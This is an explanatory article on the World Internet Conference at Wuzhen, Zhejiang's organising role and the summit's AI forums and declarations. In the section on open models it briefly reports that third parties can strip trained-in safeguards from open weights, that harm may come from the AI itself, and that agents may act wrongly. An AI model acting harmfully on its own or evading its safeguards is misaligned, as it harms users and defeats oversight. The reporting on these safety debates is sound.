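# The Zhejiang provincial government and the World Internet Conference at Wuzhen

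## What the World Internet Conference is

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is an annual meeting on internet technology and policy in Wuzhen, an old canal town in Zhejiang, the coastal province just south of Shanghai. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the Zhejiang provincial government started it in 2014. Since July 2022, the World Internet Conference has also been the name of an international organisation in Beijing, which now hosts the meeting. The meeting is called the Wuzhen Summit to distinguish it from the organisation's other events, such as an Asia-Pacific Summit in Hong Kong. The provincial government was at first a co-host and is now the organiser, which means it carries out the event. In recent years, much of the programme has been about artificial intelligence.

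The e-commerce and AI company Alibaba is based in Zhejiang's capital, Hangzhou, and China's president, Xi Jinping, worked in the province for years before he led the country. The CAC writes and enforces rules on online content, data and network security, and it also censors the internet. The filtering system that foreigners call the Great Firewall keeps people in China from reaching Google, Facebook and many Western news sites. Most disputes over the conference arise because a regulator with this job convenes a meeting about an open, shared internet.

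### How a summit runs

The 2026 summit ran from Monday 2 to Thursday 5 November and followed the usual pattern. An exhibition pavilion for open-source AI opened the day before it began, and the organisers awarded their science and technology prizes on the Monday, according to *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The opening ceremony was on Tuesday. At these ceremonies a senior Chinese official gives the keynote, and foreign politicians and the heads of international bodies also speak. The organisers also hold a main forum and many sub-forums on single subjects, which in 2026 included ways of making AI agents from different makers work together. Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries met separately, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released*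 (2026). A technology exhibition, the Light of Internet Expo, runs alongside the summit, and the organisers publish initiatives and other documents during the week.

The summit seeks international standing partly through its prizes. By the WIC's count, the 2026 science and technology awards drew more than 430 submissions from 43 countries and regions, and 20 projects won. A separate award for contributions to the internet went to Wu Jianping, an engineer of China's early networks; Alain Aina of Africa's internet community; and 15 companies, including Baidu, Tencent and the American firms IBM and AMD.

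The keynote speaker's rank roughly indicates how much the leadership cares about the conference in a given year. Xi came in person in 2015 and appeared by recorded video in most of the other early years. Li Shulei, head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, gave the keynote in 2025, according to the state broadcaster's international channel (CGTN, 2025). Premier Li Qiang gave it in 2026.

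Attendance has grown since the first conference, but the last two summits drew fewer people than the second. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported more than 1,000 guests from more than 100 countries and regions at the first. The second, in 2015, drew over 2,000 from more than 120, according to the conference text translated in DigiChina's *Wuzhen Initiative*. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reported over 1,600 participants from more than 130 countries and regions for 2025 in *Director General Daren Tang Extended Congratulations via Video* (2025). The figure for 2026 is about 1,800 from 138. The programme expanded from 24 sub-forums in 2025 to a record 27 in 2026.

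All of these totals appear to come from the organisers, and a country that sent one exhibitor counts the same as a country that sent its prime minister. China Daily reported "Internet titans" from 100 countries at the first conference, but a news agency report, *Top China official urges stronger Internet management* (2014), described China's biggest internet companies and "a sprinkling of foreign executives and officials".

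### Cyber sovereignty and the purpose of the meeting

The political idea behind the conference is cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it chooses. Xi set it out at the 2015 opening, and the Chinese foreign ministry published the English text as *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi 2015). He argues from the United Nations Charter that states are sovereign equals in all their dealings with each other, including those in cyberspace. He concludes that every country may choose its own "model of cyber regulation and Internet public policies" and take part in international rule-making on an equal footing. In his account, the principle also requires that no country seek "cyber hegemony", interfere in another's internal affairs or support online activity that undermines another's security.

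Respect for sovereignty was the first of four principles in the speech. The others were peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. Xi called order the guarantee of freedom. He then made five proposals for building a "community of shared future in cyberspace", covering infrastructure, cultural exchange, the digital economy, security and governance. Some version of that slogan has been in the summit's themes ever since.

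Xi's proposal on governance conflicted with the position of the United States and its allies. Much of the internet's technical coordination follows a "multi-stakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments make decisions together. The best-known example is ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names and network addresses. In 2015 it still did part of this work under a contract with the US government. Xi asked for a "multilateral" system "with multi-party participation", in which companies and citizens would keep a voice but states would have the leading role. Soon after the speech, the Internet Governance Project, a group of American internet policy scholars, interpreted Xi's call for sovereignty as a call for a bordered internet in which the state decides what information is available. It took "democratic" governance to mean one vote for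 each country.

This largely explains why a national regulator wanted an international meeting. The CAC can give orders to Chinese companies, but it cannot make other countries accept its rules as legitimate, and in 2014 the bodies that ran the global network followed principles that conflicted with its own. Xi complained in the speech that existing rules "hardly reflect the desires and interests of the majority of countries", and said the conference was meant to build a platform for an internet "shared and governed by all". The South China Morning Post's *Media, guests shut out of US-China cyber relations panel sessions*, on the 2018 meeting, described the event as the brainchild of Lu Wei, the CAC's first head, who later fell from power, and said its aim was to promote Beijing's narrative on governance. The Internet Governance Project noted that the organisers moved the 2015 conference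 from late October to mid-December because Xi could not make the first date.

Xi also offered foreign companies access to the Chinese market, promising them a warm welcome "as long as they abide by China's laws".

### From conference to organisation

The event has changed its form three times. In early November 2020, the CAC was still announcing a seventh World Internet Conference, partly online, with one main forum and five sub-forums (Xinhua, *China to hold 7th World Internet Conference in November*, 2020). Because of the pandemic, a smaller event called the Internet Development Forum replaced it later that month. The 2021 meeting was a hybrid, with some prominent guests appearing on screen. Official numbering now seems to include the 2020 event, since *Keynote Speech by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* (Li, 2026) calls the 2026 summit the 13th edition, which is correct only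 if 2020 counts.

The third change came on 12 July 2022, when the WIC became an international organisation. Five of its six founders are Chinese: Alibaba, Tencent, the research institute Zhejiang Lab, the national registry for internet names and the national network-emergency centre. The sixth is the GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile phone operators. A notice from the World Internet Conference (2026) on its Hong Kong meeting in April 2026 lists Zhuang Rongwen as both chair of the WIC and minister of the CAC, so the change did not bring in new leadership from outside.

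### Is it a "world" conference?

Objections began with the first meeting. In *At China online coming-out party, Beijing spells out Internet control ambition*, a Reuters report, Carsten (2014) called the vision presented there "clean, controlled and choreographed". *Tech companies must reject China's repressive internet rules* (Amnesty International, 2015) reports that police outside the venue detained seven people who were demanding access to banned websites. Officials also tried and failed to get the guests to endorse a draft declaration at a few hours' notice.

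The next year, critics complained about who could get in. Paul Mozur, a technology reporter at The New York Times, said the organisers had excluded the newspaper for the second year running, and contrasted this with the conference's slogan of a world "shared and governed by all". Hong Kong Free Press (2015), which carried Mozur's remarks, also reported that Lu Wei had told a press conference that China "only welcomes friends". The South China Morning Post's *Xi, Xiaomi and the censorship game* (2015) described how foreign guests received a free smartphone and a way round the Great Firewall, and how Chinese reporters complained of double standards. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that the hosts had suspended the sovereign internet for the same people they were recommending it to.

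Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group, and GreatFire, which tracks Chinese censorship, called for a boycott of the conference in 2015. GreatFire's co-founder Charlie Smith said that those who went were "complicit actors in the Chinese censorship regime", according to SC Media's *Non-profits call for boycott of Chinese summit*. Amnesty International's statement that year told technology companies to "say no to China's repressive internet regime" but did not ask them to stay away, although some accounts list Amnesty among the groups calling for a boycott. In 2016 Amnesty International USA urged the companies attending to speak out there against China's new Cyber Security Law.

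The most careful look at attendance is *China's World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018), from DigiChina, an American project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. It sorted the foreign guests by rank. Russia and the Central Asian states had sent high-level delegations, and in 2015 Xi greeted the prime ministers of Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan from the podium. The European Commission sent mid-level officials to take notes and report back. The United States sent junior embassy staff because it did not want to appear to support an alternative to the multi-stakeholder model. Attendance by Western companies varied with the political climate, with few chief executives in 2016 and those of Apple, Google and Cisco in 2017.

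DigiChina's more serious criticism was that the two camps on internet governance barely engaged with each other at Wuzhen. It found one useful exception, a closed session in which a senior CAC official listened to foreign companies and governments on the Cybersecurity Law. Someone who attended a US-China panel in 2018, which the organisers closed to press and other guests, also told the South China Morning Post that the talk had been constructive, so the frank exchanges seem to have taken place in private.

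### Why people go

Fadi Chehadé, then head of ICANN, attended the conference in 2014 and 2015 and agreed to co-chair a committee advising its organisers. Three Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, said they were "surprised and dismayed" in a letter excerpted by CircleID (2016), an internet industry site. Chehadé replied that attending was not endorsement, and that defenders of the multi-stakeholder model had to be present for "those tough conversations" at a fragile moment for the model (ICANN, 2016). He would serve on the committee in a personal capacity after leaving ICANN, unpaid but with travel costs covered, and meant to use the post to argue for a single, open internet.

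The case for attending the conference is better than the case for advising it, because a guest can disagree in public, while an adviser helps the host run it well. The Internet Governance Project took roughly this position, opposing boycotts of China but calling membership of the committee a mistake. Three years later, DigiChina found that the camps still hardly talked, which is also evidence against Chehadé's hopes for the conference.

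Companies had plainer reasons for attending. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told the 2017 opening that its theme of openness and shared benefits was "a vision we at Apple share", and spoke of five million jobs that Apple supported in China, according to the text Apple published (Cook, 2017, *Tim Cook’s remarks at the 4th World Internet Conference*). Earlier that year Apple had removed apps for getting round the firewall from its Chinese app store. Criticism followed, and Cook answered days later that countries make their own laws and a company can take part or stand aside, but "nothing ever changes from the sidelines". He also hoped that some of the apps would return (Marinova, 2017, *‘I Believe Strongly in Freedoms.’ Tim Cook Responds to Criticism*). Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 and wanted a way back. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, talked at Wuzhen about small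 Chinese firms that reach foreign customers through Google. Analysts told the Associated Press that such guests helped give credibility to Beijing's version of the internet (Chan, 2017, *Apple, Google at Chinese internet fest shows lure of market*).

UN bodies seem to attend for the development agenda, judging by their officials' remarks there. The message in the United Nations' *Opening Ceremony 2025 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit* (2025) focused on the 2.6 billion people still offline. In 2026 Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, asked delegates to turn the principle of openness into results. WIPO was a formal supporter of the 2025 summit.

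There is little independent reporting on the recent summits. In a story on the 2025 meeting, published by Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK as *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), Reuters called the event "government-organised". The story also showed that the programme includes pessimistic views. Chen Deli, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, which had skipped China's other big technology conferences that year, told the audience that AI could take over most human work within 20 years and that its effect on society looked negative. Detailed accounts of the 2026 opening come mostly from state media. These include China's Xinhua and the Global Times, a party newspaper, and Cuba's state agency, for which Diez Millán (2026) wrote *China por Internet centrado en las personas y más cooperación digital* from Wuzhen. According to the Global Times report, *China champions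 open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026), Premier Li promised technology sharing and spoke against a "digital iron curtain".

Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister and labour minister, fits the 2018 pattern least of all the guests, as a far more senior European than the note-takers from Brussels. The day before the opening, *Yolanda Díaz se reúne con la ministra de Trabajo de China* (Montoya, 2026) reported in the Spanish press on her meeting with China's labour minister, at which she was looking for allies on AI rules that protect workers. Her speech at Wuzhen drew on "Spring Silkworms", a story by the town's most famous writer, Mao Dun, in which a farmer, Old Tongbao, raises a fine crop of cocoons but ends up deeper in debt when the price collapses. Díaz argued that data labellers, content moderators and delivery riders are today's Tongbaos, while a few technology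 oligarchs gather a power that nobody has held before. This account of the speech comes from a Chinese state news agency's feature, *东西问丨西班牙第二副首相为何在乌镇峰会提到“通宝”？* (2026), on the overseas-Chinese news site 中国侨网. Xinhua's English report on the opening quoted her praise of open-source AI and of the summit as "a way of common governance", but did not mention the oligarchs.

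## What the Zhejiang government does at the summit

Zhejiang's formal role at the Wuzhen Summit changed in 2022 from co-host to organiser (*chengban*). The host (*zhuban*) of a Chinese official event is the body that owns it. At a press conference in Beijing on 30 October 2014, Lu Wei named the CAC and the provincial government as joint hosts of the first meeting, according to a transcript from the State Council's information office (国务院新闻办, 2014). The organisers then were lower-ranking bodies: the province's internet office, its industry commission, the national registry for internet names, and the government of Tongxiang, the small city that includes Wuzhen.

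The official wording changed with the November 2022 summit, the first after the WIC became an organisation. In the official notice, which China Daily (2022) carried, the WIC was the host and the provincial government "executively organized" the event. The co-organisers were the provincial internet office, the industry department and the governments of Tongxiang and of Jiaxing, the larger city that administers it. The September 2026 announcement on Xinhua's website (新华网, *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会将于11月2日至5日举行*, 2026) divides the roles the same way, with the WIC as host (*zhuban*) and the province as executive organiser (*chengban*).

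The CAC and the province were joint hosts of the early meetings, and many reference pages still describe them that way. China Daily's *World Internet Conference* (2018), an overview of the first five meetings, also lists them as hosts. English wording is an unreliable guide to their roles, however. China Daily's *Wuzhen to host 3rd World Internet Conference* (2016) called them co-organisers when they were normally described as hosts.

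The province's formal rank fell in 2022, but its work seems to have changed little, since much the same provincial and city offices appear in the notices of 2014 and 2022. The bigger change was that the CAC was no longer listed as a host, although its director chairs the organisation that replaced it as host.

### Who controls the host

The WIC's council takes the organisation's formal decisions. Zhuang Rongwen chaired the council's eighth session, held in Wuzhen on 6 November 2025, China Daily reported. The council adopted the annual work report, set up committees on e-commerce and on digitising cultural heritage, confirmed new leaders for the AI committee and approved a list of proposed members. Zhuang runs the CAC and is a deputy head of the party's Publicity Department in Beijing.

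The secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, also comes from the regulator. Ren was its deputy director in 2014 and sat beside Lu Wei at the October press conference, where he answered a question about access for journalists.

Two of the six founding members are based in Zhejiang: Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab, which official English texts often spell Zhijiang Lab. According to Xinhua, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued at the 2026 summit that AI can only become widespread if it is open source, and the laboratory showed its scientific model in the open-source pavilion. The two founders' seats give Zhejiang's technology sector a place in the organisation, but there is no sign that they give the governor a vote. The provincial government is not a founder, and the report on the 2025 council session mentions no provincial official.

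Within days of the WIC's founding, David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and party language, disputed its claim to be an international organisation. State media had reported more than 100 members from nearly 20 countries. In the project's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022), Bandurski predicted that the secretariat would operate from inside the CAC, making the WIC "a limb of the Party's formal external propaganda apparatus". He expected the committees to include foreigners, but mainly to make the body look representative. He asked other countries to press for transparency and to hold companies and individuals responsible for joining, and proposed a "WIC Hall of Shame".

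Bandurski mistakenly placed a summit in Zhejiang that week, but the 2022 meeting was in November. His prediction about control has proved much more accurate. The CAC's current director chairs the WIC and a former CAC deputy director runs its secretariat, which is hard to reconcile with independence from the regulator. Knowing who employs and pays the secretariat's staff would be better evidence, but neither the 2022 notice nor the report on the 2025 council session covers this.

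The description of foreign participants as "unwitting" is less convincing. The GSMA, the one foreign founder, has members that sell equipment and services in China. It planned to bring Qualcomm and other companies to the 2026 exhibition to show a prototype 6G system, according to the provincial news site Zhejiang Online. Bandurski also expected technology executives to justify taking part as lobbying and networking. Executives who reason that way take part knowingly, though they may still lend the organisation credibility it has not earned.

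### How Wuzhen became the permanent site

Lu Wei told the 2014 press conference that experts and internet companies had suggested a world conference in China, and that the party's Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatisation had approved the idea. A panel of experts then searched the country for a site. It wanted a place, preferably a small town like Davos, that had a developed internet economy and could represent China's traditional culture. Lu said the panel judged Wuzhen the best choice and suitable as a permanent home.

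This account understates how active the regulator was. Creemers (2014), a scholar of Chinese media law, pointed out in *China's Internet Gambit* that the CAC handled the leading group's daily work, so the body that approved the conference depended on the office that would host it. Creemers called the event a "coming-out party" for Lu and the CAC, which had just grown from a department of another office into a power in its own right.

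Li Qiang, who opened the 2026 summit as premier, was governor of Zhejiang in 2014. Asked how the province had won the conference, he credited the central government's planning and its trust in Zhejiang, but added that the province had actively sought the event. The case for Zhejiang was mostly commercial. By Li's figures, platforms based in the province handled about 85% of China's online retail and 70% of its cross-border e-commerce, and Alibaba had just completed a record share offering in New York. Li wanted the conference to help build a trillion-yuan "information economy".

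The two explanations are compatible. The central government decided to hold a conference and chose the place, and the province lobbied for it. It is impossible to judge from a press conference how much the lobbying mattered, because everyone there had reason to be gracious.

Tongxiang's party secretary, Lu Yuedong, argued for Wuzhen on practical grounds: it had 13 star-rated hotels that could sleep 2,500 guests, more than 100 meeting rooms, and experience of over 700 meetings in the previous year. The Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News reported that the town stopped selling tourist tickets to Xizha, its canal-side scenic quarter, from the day before the first conference opened.

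The press conference also showed how the two hosts divided the work. Lu Wei took the questions about internet governance, blocked foreign websites and hacking. Li Qiang took questions about the choice of Wuzhen and whether Zhejiang could produce another Alibaba, and ended by joking that he was still advertising for the province. Li later toured the first conference's exhibition with Lu, according to China Daily (2015).

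### Running the event

Provincial leaders now describe the summit more as an assignment than as a prize. *刘捷检查2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会筹备工作* (陆, 2026) reports that Governor Liu Jie inspected the site on 31 October 2026, two days before the start, and called the summit a "major political task" that Xi and the party's central leadership had given to Zhejiang. Such inspections are routine. Che Jun, then acting governor, made one in October 2016.

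The province sets up a leading group to coordinate the work, a temporary committee that brings different departments under senior officials. Dong Zhao, a deputy director of the provincial industry department, heads the group's own informatisation department, which is responsible for the technology exhibition, a deal-signing conference, a start-up competition and the Zhejiang sub-forum, according to 新华网's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇即将召开 浙江“一展一会一赛一论坛”亮点纷呈* (2026). Each of these four events has a working group under an official from the industry department or the head of a provincial institute or centre.

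Publicity officials are as prominent as industrial ones. Li Yanyi, head of the provincial party's publicity department, helped present the 2026 programme in Beijing with Ren Xianliang and Tongxiang's party secretary, Wang Jian. She later joined the governor's inspection. Zhao Lei, who runs the provincial internet office, is also a deputy head of the publicity department. Zhuang holds the equivalent national posts, so those who prepare the summit in Zhejiang work in the same party and regulatory hierarchies as those who control its host.

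Much of the province's contribution is physical. The permanent venue, the Wuzhen Internet International Convention and Exhibition Centre, was ready for the third conference in 2016. In October that year, Xinhua reported that Wang Shu, a winner of the Pritzker architecture prize, had led the design of the 81,000-square-metre complex, which has conference, reception and exhibition halls. Liu also visited a separate exhibition centre and an internet science museum in 2026, and the organisers opened Puyuan, another old town in Tongxiang, as an additional venue.

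The province recruits summit staff from its universities. *青春赴盛会！945名“小梧桐”志愿者出征护航世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (石 and 王, 2026) reports 945 volunteers from 23 universities in 2026. They worked in ten groups, on tasks such as interpreting, receiving guests and guiding visitors, and 45% had already helped at a large event. Much less information has been published about security. Liu told officials to prepare and rehearse contingency plans and to make sure that security, transport and medical services worked together without gaps, but the report on the inspection gives no figures for police or guards.

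In 2026 the organisers let the public book places at some of the summit's events for the first time. The options included the exhibition, the open-source pavilion and a new series of public lectures. According to Xinhua, the public days were 4 and 5 November. The provincial internet office set out the full rules in a notice, which the news site 中国宁波网 carried in October. Visitors had to register through a mini-programme in the Chinese apps WeChat or Alipay and buy a ticket for the venue. Only people with a mainland Chinese identity card could book, which excluded foreigners living in China.

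*乌镇“网事”丨25场活动向公众开放 智慧乌镇静待客来* (刘, 楼 and 孙, 2026) reports that 25 activities were open for booking just before the summit, and cites a technical manager's figure of 4.85 million clicks on the mini-programme. There were just under 10,000 bookings, which is the better measure of public interest. Even so, opening these activities to the public is a real change from 2014, when the town closed its main sights to tourists for the conference.

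The summit's cost is harder to establish than any of this. *本届乌镇峰会提出18条倡议促开放发展* (陈, 2026), Zhejiang Online's report on the closing press conference, gives the total value of the deals signed that week but no budget for the event. The reports on the governor's inspection don't include a budget either, so the province publicises what the summit brings in without a comparable figure for what it spends.

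### What provincial leaders say at Wuzhen

The province has a short speaking part at the opening ceremony. Wang Hao, Zhejiang's party secretary and most senior official, spoke at the openings in 2024 and 2025. Xinhua's report on the 2026 opening, *李强出席2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式并发表主旨演讲* (伍 and 商, 2026), names only one speaker besides the premier, Yolanda Díaz, but indicates that there were others. Wang may have spoken again, but the report does not mention a provincial speech.

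Governor Liu spoke after Zhuang at the main forum that afternoon, and they divided the subject much as Lu Wei and Li Qiang had in 2014. *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会主论坛举行* (陆, 2026) summarises both speeches. Zhuang spoke about managing risk, exchange between civilisations and a fairer system of global internet governance that respects each country's cyber sovereignty. Liu described Zhejiang's plan to become a centre of AI innovation, praised the performance of its large models and offered to work with others on open-source technology. The summary of Liu's speech does not mention sovereignty or global rules.

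The province has full charge of the Zhejiang sub-forum, which is also about industry. The sub-forum had met twelve times by October 2026, and the programme for that year's session covered AI as a source of economic growth. Besides speeches, the session had a new part for launching research results and another for demonstrating possible uses of AI, including brain-computer interfaces and computing networks in space. An official in charge said the aim was to move from listening to opinions to seeing results. If the province wanted to influence the rules for AI, it could have used this session to propose some, but the published programme has no such item.

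The best evidence of provincial influence on the governance agenda is the AI Wuzhen Dialogue, a new panel at the 2026 main forum on building a global open-source AI ecosystem. Li Yanyi presented it at the September press conference and said "we will invite" leading figures in open-source models and top scientists, according to China Daily's *2026 WIC Wuzhen Summit set for November, focusing on openness* (2026). The province may therefore have helped choose the speakers, and Zhejiang's companies have a lot of open-source work to show. But Li could equally have been speaking for the organisers as a whole. Zhuang traced the summit's message on AI to a statement by Xi in July and to the premier's keynote.

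The province has real choices about exhibitions, business events and public access, and perhaps about who sits on a panel. On governance it mostly carries out what Beijing has decided, and afterwards it also follows instructions given at the summit. On 14 November 2026 Wang Hao chaired a meeting of the provincial party's standing committee to study the premier's Wuzhen speech and decide how Zhejiang should act on it. According to Zhejiang Online, the committee called for faster work on AI innovation and open source, and for the province to make more use of the summit's results.

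## AI forums and declarations at Wuzhen

The texts from Wuzhen do not bind any government or company. The WIC or one of its committees issues them, and guests do not sign them. The organisers adopted this method after failing to get the whole meeting to endorse a declaration at the first conference, in 2014. They had slipped a draft under delegates' hotel doors overnight, but dropped it after some delegates objected.

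In 2015 the organising committee issued the Wuzhen Initiative in its own name, so guests who disagreed with it no longer had to refuse to endorse it. This also made the text much weaker evidence of agreement, and no government took on a commitment by sending a representative. The same is true of the later texts on AI.

### The AI committee

The WIC had turned to AI by its 2023 summit, producing a text on responsible generative AI less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In 2024 AI became part of the summit's official theme, "Embracing a People-centered and AI-for-good Digital Future". The WIC also made more lasting changes to its organisation that year. The summit programme included the founding of a special committee on AI, a cooperation programme for think tanks and an international institute for digital training, according to China's central government (2024), in *2024 World Internet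 Conference Wuzhen Summit opens in east China*.

The Specialized Committee on AI works all year, mostly in Beijing, and has separate programmes on safety and on standards. One of its chairs is Zeng Yi, a researcher on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng runs the safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The vice-chairs include executives of two Chinese security companies, QiAnXin and 360.

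The committee's safety reports start as an outline that Zeng's programme presents at a seminar. In June 2025, more than 20 experts met in Beijing to discuss the outline of that year's report (China Daily, 2025). The resulting World Internet Conference report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, lists contributors from Cambridge, Alibaba Cloud, a government telecoms research institute and the national registry for internet names, among others. The list does not separate people who supplied material from those who only commented, so being listed does not prove that someone agrees with the report.

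AI governance also had a larger place in the 2025 summit. China Daily (2025) reported that at a forum on frontier models, the most capable AI models, the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, called AI "an irreversible trend of our time" and said that China would keep prioritizing its development in the five-year plan for 2026–30. Although the CAC is a regulator, these remarks were mostly about growth. Other speakers at the forum put as much weight on responsible governance as on technical progress.

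Some of the WIC's AI texts come from Zhejiang. The think-tank programme published the WIC's *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide* in April 2026. The Wuzhen Institute of Digital Civilization and a centre at Zhejiang University produced it, and Fang Xingdong leads both.

### The 2026 safety report

The committee began its next report on 20 March 2026, when more than 50 experts met in Beijing and online to discuss the outline. Zeng said the report would cover where the world agrees and disagrees about AI risk, whether existing rules can keep up with frontier models, and how governments, companies and researchers could coordinate better. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), the experts came from UNESCO, the OECD and WIPO, from several universities, and from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax.

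This mix of people may be the committee's most useful feature. Chinese developers and a Cambridge risk researcher discussed in detail what the dangers are. DigiChina saw no such detailed discussion between the two camps on internet governance in 2018. However, nothing in the WIC's account indicates that UNESCO or the OECD approved the text.

The committee held another seminar on 15 July, two days before Shanghai's World AI Conference opened. Ren Xianliang, the WIC's secretary-general, spoke in person, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, spoke by video. The participants concluded that misuse of models, cyberattacks, false information and the spread of AI across borders were increasingly connected, and that no single country, institution or technical approach could manage them alone. One of their three recommendations was to improve the identification, assessment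 and monitoring of risks as models gain new abilities. This account comes from JRJ's *前沿AI安全风险协同治理”研讨会在京召开提三点建议* (2026), a digest that the financial news site generated with AI, so the details may be unreliable.

If the digest is right, the conclusions were sensible and very general. They set no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release and assigned no task to any specific government or company.

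The WIC released the finished report at the November summit as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, with a subtitle on understanding risk and governing it together. The organisers plan a new edition every year. When Xinhua covered the close of the summit, it listed the report's title with that of a guide to e-commerce in developing economies but mentioned none of the report's findings. The organisers publicised their initiative on open AI far more than the report.

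### The action initiative on open AI

The WIC issued the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence at the 2026 main forum. Ren described it at the closing press conference as 18 proposals under four heads:

- openness and development
- security and trustworthiness
- dialogue and governance
- mutual benefit and inclusiveness

According to the initiative, computing power, data and skilled people matter more and more in AI, but a few places have most of them, so only a minority of countries and companies can build and apply large general-purpose models. This may create a new digital divide. The WIC asks countries to share computing power and high-quality datasets, set up a seed fund for open-source work, and help developing countries adapt open models to local needs. These details are from a summary by CCTV, the state broadcaster, in JRJ's *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享*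 (2026).

Of the proposals, a shared computing pool is the hardest to carry out, because somebody has to buy the chips, pay for the electricity and decide whose work runs first. Shared datasets cost less but raise questions of privacy and ownership. A seed fund needs money and a manager. CCTV's summary gives no amount, manager or starting date, and it names no government that has agreed to contribute.

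Local adaptation is already happening without the initiative. Xinhua gave the example of Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, who used Alibaba's open model Qwen to build Sunflower, a system that gives farmers advice on weather and crops in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise. He needed no international agreement to do this, but more computing power would probably help projects like his, so the proposed computing pool could add the most of the proposals, if anyone paid for it.

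The theme of the summit's ministerial meeting was people-centred AI development for the benefit of all, and participants exchanged views on cooperation and governance. Science and Technology Daily mentioned no joint statement or pledge from the ministers, and it presented the action initiative as an outcome of the summit rather than something the ministers had adopted.

### The argument about open models

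The strongest discussion of safety in 2026 was at the Wuzhen Dialogue on AI, where company heads and developers of open models talked about open source, security and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). Open models have weights, the numbers learned in training, that anyone can download and run for free.

Liu Dayiheng, who leads the development of Qwen's language models at Alibaba, explained why open models carry extra risks. A developer can repair a fault in a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall open weights once they have spread. A closed model can also have filters around it, while an open model depends on the safe behaviour trained into it, which third-party developers may get round. Open release also spreads AI faster. Guangming Online, the website of a national party newspaper, reported Liu's remarks in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*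 (2026).

Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said that closed models are dangerous too, because a system that generates text or images can do harm whether people download it or use it online. Gao added that the malice may come from a person or from the AI itself, and accepted that open source could make these problems bigger. Colleagues at DeepSeek were analysing their models and limiting some abilities of the open ones.

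Gao is right about closed models, but this does not answer Liu's point about recall. An open model and a closed one can have the same fault on the day of release. A month later, the closed model may be safe, while copies of the open one still have the fault on computers its developer does not know about.

DeepSeek's practice fits the problem Liu described better than Liu's own remedy does. If others can strip out safeguards and no one can take back the weights, a developer's most reliable control is over what goes into the model before release. Liu doubted that restricting openness could solve the problem at its root and wanted to rely more on laws and technical standards. A law can punish a company that removes safeguards in a country that enforces it, but it is much less useful against an anonymous user abroad. CCTV's *2026世界人工智能大会推动AI全球治理从倡议驶向行动* (2026) reports that downloads of Chinese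 open models have already passed 10 billion.

Limiting a model's abilities also has drawbacks. The ability to find software flaws helps people who defend networks as well as those who attack them, so removing it from a model also deprives the defenders. Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer, said that openness does not require everyone to publish everything, but that restrictions should be justified, proportionate and transparent. Guangming Online did not report which abilities DeepSeek holds back or how it chooses them. DeepSeek would have to publish both to meet Quaynor's standard.

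The panel was not neutral about open models, since Alibaba and DeepSeek have built much of their international reputation on them. Guangming Online quoted nobody from the session who wanted developers to keep the most capable models closed. John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association, made the firmest demand, saying that providers of open-source models had to overcome the safety problem. The Economic Daily's *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026) reports that Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab (not the Tongxiang party secretary of the same name), also warned that open source does not mean there are no boundaries.

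Today's models are prone to harmful output and to behaviour that people don't intend, and Zeng Yi thought that developing countries should set up their own risk assessment even if they have little computing power. The spread of open models is one reason to do so, because a government whose hospitals and schools run a downloaded model cannot rely on a foreign developer to watch over it. The risk grows when the model is an agent, which carries out tasks by itself. Ye Jian, the president of 360, said that models used to say the wrong thing and agents may now do the wrong thing. The distinction is a good one, though Ye's company sells software for restraining agents.

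### Wuzhen and Shanghai

China's main venue for AI diplomacy is the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation there in 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement that founded it. MLex, a news service on regulation, called the World AI Cooperation Organization the first intergovernmental AI body in *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

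The rank of the speakers and guests supports the same conclusion. Xi gave the keynote in Shanghai in 2026, and the premier gave the one in Wuzhen. People's Daily, in publishing the chair's statement, noted that the president of Kazakhstan and the prime minister of Cambodia were in Shanghai. The introduction to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, called the Shanghai meeting a crucial place for Beijing to promote an alternative model of AI development.

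The two conferences have much the same message. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Xi made four points in Shanghai: openness, including open source; security and human control of AI; learning between civilisations; and better global governance. Zhuang Rongwen's speech at Wuzhen in November covered most of them. Delegates at Wuzhen also promoted the new organisation. The head of Nicaragua's telecoms regulator praised it as an important platform for exchanging knowledge and training people.

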